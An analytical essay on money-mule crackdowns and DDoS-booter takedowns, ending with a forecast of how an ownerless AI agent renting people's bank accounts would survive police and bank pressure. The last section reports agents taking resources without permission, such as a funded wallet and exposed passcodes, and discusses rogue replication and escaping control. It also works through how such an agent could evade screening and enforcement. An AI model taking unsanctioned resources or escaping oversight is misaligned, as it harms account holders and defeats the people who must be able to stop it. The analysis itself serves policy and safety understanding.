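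Firms also have reasons not to report young people in particular. Professional Security's *FCA on money mules* explains that a filing requires evidence that the mule knew what they were doing, and that some firms had policies against reporting customers in certain age groups. A firm that became more lenient towards students would reduce the Cifas count without affecting recruiters.

### EMMA's reach compared with the size of the problem

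Police and banks identified about 49,000 mules in nine EMMA rounds over eight years. British firms now close that many suspected mule accounts in about eleven weeks. EMMA 9 identified 10,759 mules in more than 25 countries, roughly the number of suspected mule accounts that British firms close in 16 days.

The FCA's figure counts suspected accounts, though, not people. The Financial Times, as Outseer quotes it, wrote of more than 225,000 "people", but one mule may hold accounts at several banks. Banks may also be wrong about customers fairly often, since they don't have to convince a court before closing an account.

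Even if each suspected mule had four accounts and half of the suspicions were mistaken, the 2025 closures would represent about 30,000 real mules in one country alone, nearly three times the number identified in EMMA 9.

EMMA may still achieve things that account closures can't, because police, unlike banks, can question a mule about the recruiter or search a flat for phones. Police made about 6,500 arrests over the nine rounds. Some British closures may also have started with information that police shared through EMMA. But banks evidently remove most mules through their routine work.

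The three annual figures add up to about 650,000 closed accounts, which also gives some idea of how quickly recruiters find replacements. Unless recruiters had built up an enormous reserve beforehand, they must have found new accounts nearly as fast as firms closed the old ones. Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports that organised groups are still moving dirty money.

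Speed helps explain how they manage it. In the RUSI study, mules moved more than half of the money out of their accounts within an hour, mostly through the UK's instant payment system. A mule account only needs to stay open for an afternoon to be useful, so a bank that closes it the next morning punishes the mule but barely affects the fraud. Firms could close twice as many accounts this way without making stolen money much harder to move, because they would need to stop the first payment.

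### More mules, more detection or more fraud

A rising count could mean that there are more mules, that police and banks find a larger share of them, or that fraudsters have more stolen money to move and so need more accounts. All three could be true at once.

Better detection almost certainly accounts for part of the British rise. The FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023) criticised weak controls and gave examples of good practice for other firms to copy. Banks also have better tools, including software that checks a customer's device, location and payment patterns (Pinsent Masons, 2023). At least some of this probably led to more closures. Nobody can say how much better detection contributed, because banks don't know how many mule accounts they miss.

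More fraud is also part of the explanation, but demand for mules doesn't rise in proportion to it. In the first half of 2023, Irish fraud in which victims made the transfers themselves rose by 25.6%, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *APP investment scams on the rise* (2024). The money passing through mule accounts rose by nearly 50%, and Niamh Davenport of the banking federation suggested in The Irish Times' *Almost 50% jump in cash passing through Irish money mule accounts* (2023) that text-message scams and investment fraud might be behind the increase. Yet the number of mule accounts had dropped from about 3,000 to just over 2,600.

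Criminals had put more money through each account. BPFI gave the average as about €10,000, more than double the year before, although dividing its totals gives only about €6,700. On either figure, criminals moved more stolen money without recruiting more mules. The number of mules could also fall while fraud gets worse, if each fraud is larger. In 2025, the value of Irish payment fraud rose by 27%, while the number of fraudulent payments barely changed.

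British fraud figures are less helpful. Fraud's share of all crime rose from about 40% in the FCA's earlier review to a record 45% in the year to March 2025, but that share can grow simply because burglary and theft are falling.

Actual growth in the supply of mules is the hardest of the three to detect. One way is to ask young people whether recruiters have contacted them, since their answers don't depend on how well banks search. In Irish surveys, 45% of 18- to 24-year-olds said in 2024 that someone had asked them, or a person they knew, to move money through an account. The share fell to 30% in 2025 but was back to almost half in 2026, according to The Irish Times. The share who would consider doing it for a cut of the money fell from 34% in 2024 to 27% in 2025.

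These swings are probably too uncertain to show a trend. The 2025 survey covered 1,000 people of all ages, so only about 100 would have been aged 18 to 24, which gives a margin of error of around nine percentage points. The question also includes approaches to friends, so one active recruiter on a campus could account for dozens of positive answers. The surveys do show that, after years of #DontBeAMule campaigns, recruiters still reach a large part of the age group they most want.

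Better detection and more fraud could explain most of the increase in Italy and the UK, without much growth in the number of people willing to act as mules. But the evidence that mules became scarcer is even weaker, consisting of one Irish series with a gap in its coverage and one British series that depends on firms' willingness to report.

### Whether numbers would have risen faster without crackdowns

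A rising count of mules doesn't prove that a crackdown failed, especially when the crackdown itself produces the count. Defenders of EMMA can argue that fraud was growing anyway and that there would be even more mules without the crackdowns. They may be right, but they could make the same argument if Italy had found 8,790 mules in 2023 instead of 879. To test the argument, we would need to know what would have happened without EMMA.

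Removing mules can't have made much difference by itself. EMMA 9 identified 10,759 mules across many countries, equal to only about 6% of the mule accounts that the largest British banks closed in roughly the same year. Any large hidden benefit would have to come from the arrests deterring other people, or from banks getting better at spotting mules for the rest of the year.

Germany is listed for EMMA 7 but not for the rounds just before and after it. Researchers could therefore compare monthly new mule accounts per 100,000 bank customers from 2020 to 2023 in Germany and in neighbouring countries whose participation didn't change. If joining EMMA deterred recruits, the German rate should have fallen relative to the others in late 2021 and perhaps gradually risen again during 2022.

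Counting account closures would be misleading, because a successful round might increase them for a few months. It would be better to count accounts by the month in which they first received stolen money, even if the bank discovered this much later, because that would reflect recruitment more than police work. Banks would also have to apply the same definition everywhere, which might be easiest for a bank that uses one detection system in several countries.

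Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because countries don't join or leave at random. A government might join because mule cases are surging, which would make EMMA look ineffective, or leave because its police are overstretched, which would make EMMA look better than it is. Evidence from several countries joining at different times would be much more convincing than evidence from Germany alone.

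Mules' pay could provide another test. If a crackdown makes willing mules harder to find, or makes them worry more about getting caught, recruiters should have to offer more. In 2019 Irish recruiters typically paid a few hundred euros for the use of an account. Police can find such offers in messages on seized phones, and researchers can find them in recruiters' advertisements. If fees rose after each round in the countries taking part but not elsewhere, a general improvement in banks' detection would not easily explain the rise. No one seems to have published the fees needed for this comparison, for Ireland or any other EMMA country.

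## Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services: a crackdown measured before and after

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures muling before and after a sweep. The closest substitute is research on DDoS-for-hire services, another cheap criminal service that police in several countries have repeatedly tried to shut down. These services, or "booters", sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks to people with little technical skill, often for about $20 a month. An attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working.

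*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked DDoS attacks worldwide over two years in which police twice seized the websites of DDoS-for-hire services. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first seizures but recovered within about six weeks. They did not clearly fall after the second seizures.

### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police also arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. On 5 May 2023 US authorities seized 13 more addresses, belonging to 11 booters. Nine of the 11 had come back after losing an address in December.

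Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had meanwhile set up fake booters, expecting customers of the seized sites to move to them. People who registered got a warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. In March 2023 the NCA revealed the operation to make customers doubt whether any booter was genuine. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded quickly after peaking at the end of December.

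The researchers worked closely with the police. They tested booters every week, ranked the largest and hosted the page that people saw when they visited a seized address. This gave them data that outsiders rarely get. Their conclusions are not very flattering to the operation, although working with the police could have inclined them to present it as a success.

### How the researchers measured attacks

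Vu and colleagues used four sources, only one of which relied on booters' own reports. Two were networks of decoy computers called Hopscotch and AmpPot. In a common type of booter attack, which uses an internet protocol called UDP, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured computers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the computers send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys imitate these computers and record the requests.

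The third source was alerts from customers of Netscout, a company that helps networks withstand DDoS attacks. The alerts also cover attacks that use another protocol, TCP, and have less to do with booters. The fourth was the running totals that about three-quarters of booters publish on their websites. Booters claimed about 55 million attacks a week before the December seizures, hundreds of times as many as either decoy network recorded. They have a reason to exaggerate, but the week-to-week changes are still informative if they exaggerate by a similar amount each time.

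For each source, the researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a statistical model suited to counts that vary a lot. It uses the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate the expected number of attacks each week, and estimates how far the counts after a seizure differed from that number. The researchers also included Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, as a comparison.

| Source | Attacks per week before and after the December 2022 seizures | Estimated effect, December 2022 | Estimated effect, May 2023 | Estimated effect, Christmas 2021 |
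|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot (UDP) | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| Netscout (UDP) | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| Netscout (TCP) | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

*Weekly numbers are approximate. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients that Vu and colleagues published. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.*

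The fall in attacks after December 2022 appears in all four sources and mainly affected UDP attacks, as one would expect if the seizures caused it. It lasted at most about six weeks. In the Hopscotch data, attacks then rose above their earlier level.

The Christmas column is a reason for caution, because in two of the sources UDP attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, without any seizures, as they did a year later. Since the 2022 fall was consistent across all the sources, Vu and colleagues think the seizures probably contributed to it, but they treat its size as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. They also tried several start and end dates for each effect and chose the ones that fitted best, which can make an effect look stronger than it is.

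The May 2023 result is uncertain. AmpPot's estimate of a 33% fall has a margin of error from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, so a substantial effect is possible judging by that source alone. But Netscout's UDP data and the booters' own totals give more precise estimates, which make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely.

### Which booters came back

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most moved to a similar web address with a different ending. The other 23 stayed closed. Two of their operators openly gave up, offering their software for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest left quietly.

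All 11 of the booters seized in May came back, typically after 42 hours. Nine of them were in the May group only because they had already returned once, and the least committed operators had gone by then, so the May returns are not good evidence that operators had learned to ignore seizures. Police also seized about a quarter as many addresses in May as in December, so a smaller effect was to be expected even if operators had learned nothing.

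The returning booters lost most of their customers. After the December seizures, their new addresses drew about 5,000 visits a day, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 for the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway, so many customers must have found other services or methods. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one, which suggests they already knew several booters. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to new, smaller booters.

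In an earlier operation, in December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter addresses. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified 58 such addresses under three common endings (.com, .net and .org) and found that many alternatives remained after the seizures. *Booting the booters* (also 2019) evaluated the operation with the statistical method that Vu and colleagues later adopted. Attacks took about six weeks to recover in 2018 as well. Police seized more than three times as many addresses in December 2022, but the effect didn't last noticeably longer.

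Police have continued the takedowns since then. In April 2026 an operation involving 21 countries took down 53 web addresses, and police sent users more than 75,000 warnings, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions. That month the U.S. Justice Department acknowledged in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026) that booters had "continued to proliferate". *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) describes a booter that lost a web address in 2022 and was still operating in September 2026, when the department seized its site again.

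The researchers think continued pressure can still be worthwhile. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), their summary of the study on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that police should try to keep the market from ever seeming stable. They would count it as a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals and stopped being an easy tool for teenagers. That aim is reasonable but much more modest than permanently reducing the number of attacks.

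### Lawrence Sherman's review of police crackdowns

Short-lived effects are common in ordinary policing too. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of crackdowns on offences such as drunk driving and street drug dealing. He distinguished initial deterrence, the fall in crime during a crackdown, from residual deterrence, the reduction that continues after it ends.

Fifteen of the 18 cases showed initial deterrence, but only two of those showed a long-term effect. In most of the longer crackdowns that worked at first, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while police were maintaining or even increasing the pressure. Five studies that tracked crime after the crackdown found that some deterrence remained, and in two of them it lasted longer than the crackdown.

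*Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) reports Sherman's explanation that offenders overestimate their chance of getting caught when a crackdown starts, then gradually discover their mistake and go back to offending. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from one target to another. Police would leave before offenders learned the true risk, and offending at each target would stay lower for a while without further police effort.

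Later experiments support parts of this argument. In Philadelphia in 2009, new officers patrolled 60 violent areas on foot. Sorg and colleagues found that the effect on crime faded during 22-week patrols but not during 12-week ones, which fits Sherman's case for keeping crackdowns short. But after the experiment ended, crime was no lower in the patrolled areas than in the comparison areas, even though some commanders had kept a few patrols going. If deterrence doesn't outlast the patrols, rotating officers between areas saves much less effort.

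An experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan had more encouraging results. Police held drink-driving checkpoints either at one fixed place or at one of three places chosen at random. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) found that rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect because drivers learned to avoid them. J-PAL's summary, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, is based on an earlier draft and gives larger reductions of 29% and 30%. The program's effect disappeared about 91 days after the checks stopped.

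Residual deterrence can also be brief. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues (2020) switched patrols on and off at random in 15 high-crime places. The deterrent effect lasted four days after the last patrol and then ended abruptly, with offences 66% higher than on patrolled days.

The drop in booter attacks lasted six weeks, longer than the four days that Barnes and colleagues measured but shorter than the three months in Rajasthan. Because a seizure takes only a day, nearly all of those six weeks would count as residual deterrence if fear were the only cause. But some of the drop was probably due to lost capacity and inconvenience, since 23 booters had closed for good and customers of the others had to find a new address and register again. The attack counts can't separate these effects from fear.

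The May seizures were a poor test of Sherman's advice, because police returned to mostly the same booters within five months and he recommended moving on to different targets. EMMA's rounds don't follow his advice closely either, since most took place in the autumn and covered all the participating countries at once. A rotating version might concentrate on one country for a few weeks and then move to another without notice. But fraud groups could respond much as drivers did in Rajasthan, by using accounts in a country that police weren't targeting.

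### How far the comparison with mules holds

Booters and mule networks both replace what they lose, and police have targeted both several times. If an EMMA round works like a booter takedown, it might reduce muling for a few weeks, much like the single sweep in the earlier model. There are several reasons to think the effect would be smaller than 20–40%, and one to think it would last longer.

Police could find most booters because a booter has to be visible to attract customers. Police took half of the market offline in a day. Mules do not advertise, and there are so many that even EMMA 9 reached only a small fraction of them. If removing half of the suppliers suppressed attacks for only six weeks, removing a small percentage of mules would probably have an effect too small to detect.

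Losing a supplier also matters less to a fraud group than to a booter's customer. The customer has to find another site and decide whether to trust it, and may wonder if the NCA runs it. A fraud group with hundreds of accounts can give the next victim a different account number. It also has more reason to persist than a teenager who wanted to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Removing a particular mule is likely to have a longer-lasting effect than seizing a particular DDoS-for-hire website. The site's operator can register another address and be running again within hours, whereas a mule whose bank has closed an account may struggle to open one elsewhere, especially if banks share warnings. However, recruiters can replace that mule with a newcomer.

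This turnover also makes residual deterrence harder to achieve. Many booter operators and customers stay in the market long enough to remember a crackdown. On the hacking forum Vu and colleagues studied, users feared arrest more than they had five years earlier, and far fewer believed booters were legal. Mules often stop within weeks, so most mules recruited in spring probably weren't involved during the previous autumn's round and may never have heard of it. Recruiters do remember earlier rounds, which is another reason to aim crackdowns at them.

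Warnings offer a more promising comparison. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stayed level during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

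That effect lasted much longer than the effect of either round of seizures and cost very little, but it may not carry over to mules. The advertisements reached buyers when they were looking for an attack. In muling, the buyers are fraud groups, who know they are breaking the law. A campaign can reach only potential mules, and many of them are not searching for anything when a friend asks to use their account. Advertisements beside search results for easy online work might reach some of the others. They would probably have to run all year, since the British effect lasted only as long as the advertising did.

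## What the record predicts for an AI agent that rents people's bank accounts

The mule networks that police broke up in Spain and Ireland had people at the top who kept most of the money. An ownerless AI agent, meaning an AI system that runs and spends money with no person or company controlling it or answering for it, would have no such people. No one has publicly confirmed that such an agent exists and supports itself, so any forecast of how it would fare against the police relies on an analogy with human fraud groups. The analogy is good for some kinds of enforcement and poor for others.

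### Why software would need a person's name

An AI agent can write a program without proving its identity, but getting paid for it is harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that American banks must have procedures that let them form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. When the customer is a small company, the bank can look it up in a state registry and contact its managers, but an ownerless agent has no managers. The paper discusses a proposed type of company, the A-corp, whose AI agent would identify itself to the bank with a cryptographic key.

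*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that firms run "Know Your Agent" checks before they deal with an AI agent, including asking which legal person ultimately stands behind it. An ownerless agent would have no one to name, so it would have to borrow somebody's name or invent one. Investigators in EMMA 9 had already seen criminals pass banks' online checks with AI-made identities, so the agent might not need a real person.

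*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent might become independent in stages. At first, a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power. Next, it earns enough to cover its own costs but still depends on a particular host or an account that required an identity check. Losing either can stop it, however much money it has. It overcomes this dependence once it can copy itself to new machines faster than anyone removes the copies. In the last stage, it also revises its own methods when platforms change their rules. Qu and colleagues found parts of this in existing systems but no complete example.

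An agent can avoid depending on one person's account by renting several people's accounts or by using cryptocurrency. Anyone who holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and Qu and colleagues point to providers of AI models and computing power that accept cryptocurrency. An agent that earned and spent cryptocurrency might never need a mule. Agents would need mules mainly to receive money from customers who pay by bank transfer or card, and to pay suppliers who insist on those methods.

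An agent could lose its owner by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers an agent that trades and sells analysis, pays for its own computing from its own wallet, and keeps running after its owner dies. If special hardware seals the agent's keys, even the person who set up the agent can't extract them. Some developers might also release an agent deliberately, as an experiment.

An agent with no owner can still be stopped. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous, because whoever runs the servers can switch them off.

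### What AI agents have managed so far

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside anyone's control would earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. The scenario was hypothetical at the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested models on simplified versions of the necessary steps, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves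 onto new machines and keep running there.

AISI thought the models would probably fail in the real world, where an agent has to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of five steps had a 60% chance of success, an agent that couldn't retry would complete all five only about 8% of the time. But that assessment is more than a year old, so it may be out of date.

More recently, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these companies' agents could probably have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any human knowing about them, and may have had a motive to do so. Funding such a deployment for a year is still much harder than starting it.

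AI agents have also taken things they had no permission to use. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. When it failed to get free tokens, it used somebody's funded wallet, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens had little real value. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other agents, seemingly also OpenAI's, searched the web for passcodes people had left exposed and used them to get data from an FBI statistics site. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July, agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

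Each of these agents had an owner that could shut it down. The incidents show that an agent may look for resources its operators never offered it, which makes it less far-fetched that one would rent a bank account. They provide little evidence about whether an agent could support itself.

There is little evidence on what agents earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent whose maker said it had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a system that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with both figures would have about $32 a week left for everything else. In a 2025 test of freelance jobs, the best agent completed only 2.5% to a professional standard, but that result is too old to be a good guide to current models.

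### AI agents that hire people

An agent that rents accounts also has to find, persuade and pay the account holders. AI agents can already do most of this. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, needed a barista for a café. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whose legal employer is the company. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company also signed the shop's lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. When Luna later recommended dismissing a worker, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna could recruit workers, but the company supplied the card and the legal identity. An agent without an owner would have to get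 both from someone else.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to strangers. It holds each payment in escrow until the worker completes the task. The site claims to have more than 787,000 worker profiles. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agents hiring there usually work for a company or a developer.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the site on one day in February 2026. Posters had submitted 99 of them through software connections and the rest through the ordinary web page. People can use those connections too, so some of the 99 may not have come from AI agents. Still, one account posted 20 jobs typically 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by hand.

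One listing offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "textbook money-mule recruitment". They attribute account-fraud listings to human fraudsters who automate their posts, so this is not a case of an AI agent renting an account, but it shows that an agent could find people like these applicants on a public website, without criminal contacts. Other listings paid $3 to $5 for registering on a cryptocurrency or financial platform and passing its identity check.

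Workers often couldn't know who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings. It is also unclear how many applicants got the work, because the study's figures for filled places contradict each other. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers would need to repeat the measurement on other platforms before generalising about how common abuse is.

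There is still no public case of an AI agent renting a person's bank account to keep itself running. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, as saying he wouldn't be terribly surprised if some rogue AIs already existed. He doubts that any would last long today without substantial human help, though he expects many of them in a few years. He is well placed to judge what the models can do, but the experience with mules is more useful for predicting how well they would cope with banks and police.

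### Keeping ten accounts open

Suppose an agent wants ten working accounts at all times. The formula from the earlier model of mule supply, rearranged, gives the number of replacements it needs:

replacements per month = accounts × share lost per month

If an AI agent maintains ten rented accounts and loses 25% of them each month, it needs an average of 2.5 replacements a month. If banks or police double the loss rate to 50%, it needs five.

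| Share lost per month | Average life of an account | Replacements per month | Fees at $150 each | Fees plus $1,000 lost with each account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 2.5 | $375 | $2,875 |
| 50% | 2 months | 5 | $750 | $5,750 |
| 75% | about 6 weeks | 7.5 | $1,125 | $8,625 |

*An invented example. The fee comes from the RentAHuman listing. The $1,000 stands for money that a bank freezes or an account holder steals.*

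At these prices the fees are trivial. Even at the €900 that a Dutch recruit might get for a bank card, five replacements a month would cost €4,500. The balance lost with each account can easily be a bigger loss, which an agent can limit by moving money out quickly, as fraudsters do.

Whether the agent survives depends on its income. If it has $4,000 a month left after paying for computing, it breaks even when it loses about 35% of its accounts each month, so it can afford to lose 25% but not 50%. An agent with $40,000 left could replace all ten accounts every month, for $11,500, and keep most of its profit. Better detection by banks might therefore put a low-income agent out of business but would only reduce the profit of a high-income one.

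A sweep would hurt the agent less than a lasting rise in the rate at which it loses accounts. Closing five of its ten accounts in one day would cost it $5,750 once, if it could replace them promptly. Doubling the monthly loss rate would cost it an extra $2,875 every month, so the total would match the sweep's after two months and keep growing. DDoS attacks recovered within about six weeks after police closed half the market, and an agent with ten accounts is unlikely to need longer than that to find five people.

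The agent probably wouldn't run out of people either. British firms closed about 650,000 suspected mule accounts in three years, and recruiters kept finding more. Ten accounts are a tiny part of that market. A shortage severe enough to stop one small agent would also cripple ordinary fraud, and no crackdown on mules has come close to doing that.

### When one arrest takes all ten

The figures above assume that the agent loses each account independently of the others. With a 25% chance of losing each account in a given month, the chance of losing all ten in the same month is about one in a million.

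Suppose a single recruiter found all ten account holders and keeps their cards and passwords, and police have a 5% chance of catching him each month. This adds only about half an account to the agent's average monthly losses, but the agent now has a one in twenty chance each month of losing all ten accounts at once. If that happens, it can't receive money from its customers or pay a new recruiter through a bank. It could be late with its computing bill and stop running before it finds new accounts. A human gang could live on savings for a month and start again.

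The agent can protect itself by using more suppliers. With five recruiters who each control two accounts and face the same 5% risk, the chance that police catch all five in one month is about one in three million. This assumes the arrests are independent. If all the accounts are at one bank, or the agent operates them all from the same device, one good investigator could find them all.

Several rented accounts can also belong to the same person. The 67 mules in the Spanish case of July 2026 had at least 800 accounts between them, or about 12 each. An agent that rented ten accounts in such a network might lose them all when police arrested one person.

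However, police rarely reach the recruiters. In EMMA 9 they identified fewer than five recruiters for every hundred mules. A public hiring site is easier to find than a recruiter on a messaging app, and it may supply many agents at once. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to screen for things like requests to create accounts or move the conversation to WhatsApp. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of those was harmless. A careful agent could reword its advertisement to get around the rules, but the site had not used even this basic screening.

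### Lending an account to an agent with honest earnings

The source of the agent's money matters a great deal to the person who lends the account. A US money-laundering charge normally fails if the money did not come from crime. The EU's 2018 directive on money laundering also requires that the property come from crime, although it lets member states punish people who only suspected its origin or ought to have known. If an agent earned its money by translating documents, someone who let it use their account would probably not be laundering money.

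US law also covers clean money that someone sends into or out of the country to promote certain crimes, so the agent's purchases could matter as well as its sales.

Other offences don't require the money to come from crime. If the woman told an American bank that nobody else would use the account, prosecutors might consider bank fraud, which the FBI lists among the charges mules can face. They would have to show a scheme to get money or property from the bank by deception, which is harder when the agent only withdraws what it earned. Running an unlicensed money-transmitting business is a federal crime even if all the money is legitimate. A broker who moves agents' money through forty accounts for a fee might count as such a business, though one woman with one account probably wouldn't.

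In the EU, fraud and forgery are mostly matters of national law, so the answer could differ between Spain and Germany. But banks throughout the EU must identify the human who owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a payment is made, and an ownerless agent has no such human. If the woman told the bank the truth, it would have nobody to record and would very likely close the account. If she claimed the money was hers, she might be committing fraud or forgery, depending on the country and on what she signed. In either case, the tax office would presumably try to tax her on the agent's income.

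If an agent made its money from fraud, a person who rented out her account to it would be in the position of an ordinary mule. Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent that started out harmless might drift into crime if crime paid better. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines the criminal liability of people hired by such an agent, mainly under UK law. A court can convict a hired person even if it can't convict whoever gave the instructions. Someone who doesn't know about the crime is an "innocent agent" and isn't guilty, but someone who suspects it and avoids asking may be guilty.

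Krook illustrates the rule with an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. With an ownerless agent, nobody would be in Saunders's position. In Krook's scenario, where an agent turns to crime against its user's wishes, the user and the developer lack criminal intent and the law doesn't recognise the AI as a person. That leaves the hired human as the only one a court might convict. Prosecuting her could be justified if she knew what she was doing, but it would leave the agent running.

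### What would be harder for the police, and what would be easier

Mule investigations usually start with a victim's complaint. If an agent's customers get the translations they paid for, nobody complains. Banks might still notice that a student's account suddenly receives payments from businesses in nine countries, or that its logins always come from a data centre. These signs are weaker evidence than a theft report, and the student can say she has started a translation business.

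The spread of ordinary AI assistants could make rented accounts easier to hide. *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that customers already let assistants operate inside their bank accounts and that US banks are objecting. If banks allow this, an account rented by an ownerless agent would look much like that of any customer with an assistant. The agent would have to imitate a human customer if banks blocked assistants, and it would have the most difficulty if they admitted only registered assistants with a known owner.

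Account holders may also be easier to recruit if the work behind the payments is honest. The promise of legality did relatively well in the Dutch Instagram experiment, and although it is a lie when fraudsters make it, it would be at least partly true for an agent with honest earnings. Campaigns that tell students the money may come from human trafficking would then be less persuasive.

Police would also have no organiser to arrest if the agent had no owner, and the organiser's arrest usually does the most damage. Nobody in charge could name other people or fear prison. Any human recruiters could still go to prison, but the agent could also recruit through a website and write every message itself. Fear of punishment would deter only the people it hires.

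Unlike a gang, however, the agent must run on somebody's computers every hour of the day. A fraudster whose laptop is seized by police can buy another and still remember the plan, but an agent that loses all its machines and backups is gone. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could spread copies across providers and countries, so companies and governments could make such agents rarer but not eliminate them. That may be right in the long run, but the models in the 2025 tests were worst at this, and each new provider might ask for identification.

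The agent may also need accounts that stay open longer than a fraudster's. A fraudster can finish using a mule account in an afternoon, but an agent with regular customers and monthly bills needs one that works for months. Each time a bank closes an account, the agent has to give customers new payment details and explain why. Closures that come too late to hinder a fraud could therefore still ruin the agent's business. The agent could avoid much of this disruption by converting each payment to cryptocurrency at once, provided that an exchange would serve the account holder.

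Governments might pursue such an agent much harder than they pursue romance scammers. A government could treat an AI system running outside anyone's control as a security threat even if the system stole nothing, and intelligence agencies and technology companies could join the search. This is only a guess about political will, and governments would first have to notice the agent. When agents edited a chemistry wiki nearly 30 times between May and July 2026, outside researchers were the ones who traced them, Nolan reported in September.

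### The prediction and how to test it

The record supports a fairly firm forecast for an agent that earns clearly more than it spends, needs bank accounts, and can reach more than one source of people willing to lend them. Arresting or warning its account holders would raise its costs without stopping it. An annual sweep like an EMMA round would raise them for a few weeks at most. Constant detection by banks would raise them more, in proportion to how quickly the banks close accounts and how much money they freeze, but would stop the agent only if its costs exceeded its income.

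Three things could cut the agent off. It could lose a supplier that controls all its accounts and have no reserves. The companies that host it could act together, which would work best before it has many copies. Banks and exchanges could refuse to serve any agent without a verified owner and use checks good enough to spot an agent behind a human customer. Arresting ordinary account holders would help with these mainly by providing evidence, such as messages that lead to a recruiter or payments that lead to a hosting company.

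If the agent earns and spends only cryptocurrency, we can predict almost nothing about it from the record on mules. If it makes barely enough to pay for its computing, almost any pressure could put it out of business, including a few thefts by the people it hires.

The forecast would be wrong if police arrested a prosperous agent's account holders but left its recruiters and computers alone, and the agent then shut down or still had far fewer accounts six months later. That would mean willing people are scarcer, or more easily frightened, than the history of mules suggests. The forecast would be wrong in the other direction if an agent lost its only recruiter and all its accounts, and had ten again within days.

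The price of renting an account is probably a more practical test than an agent's full list of accounts, which nobody may ever see. The $150 offer of February 2026 is a starting point, although a single listing is a poor measure of a market. If sweeps work better than predicted, the price should jump after each one and stay high for months. If it returns to its old level within a few weeks, an AI agent can replace account holders as easily as fraudsters have done.
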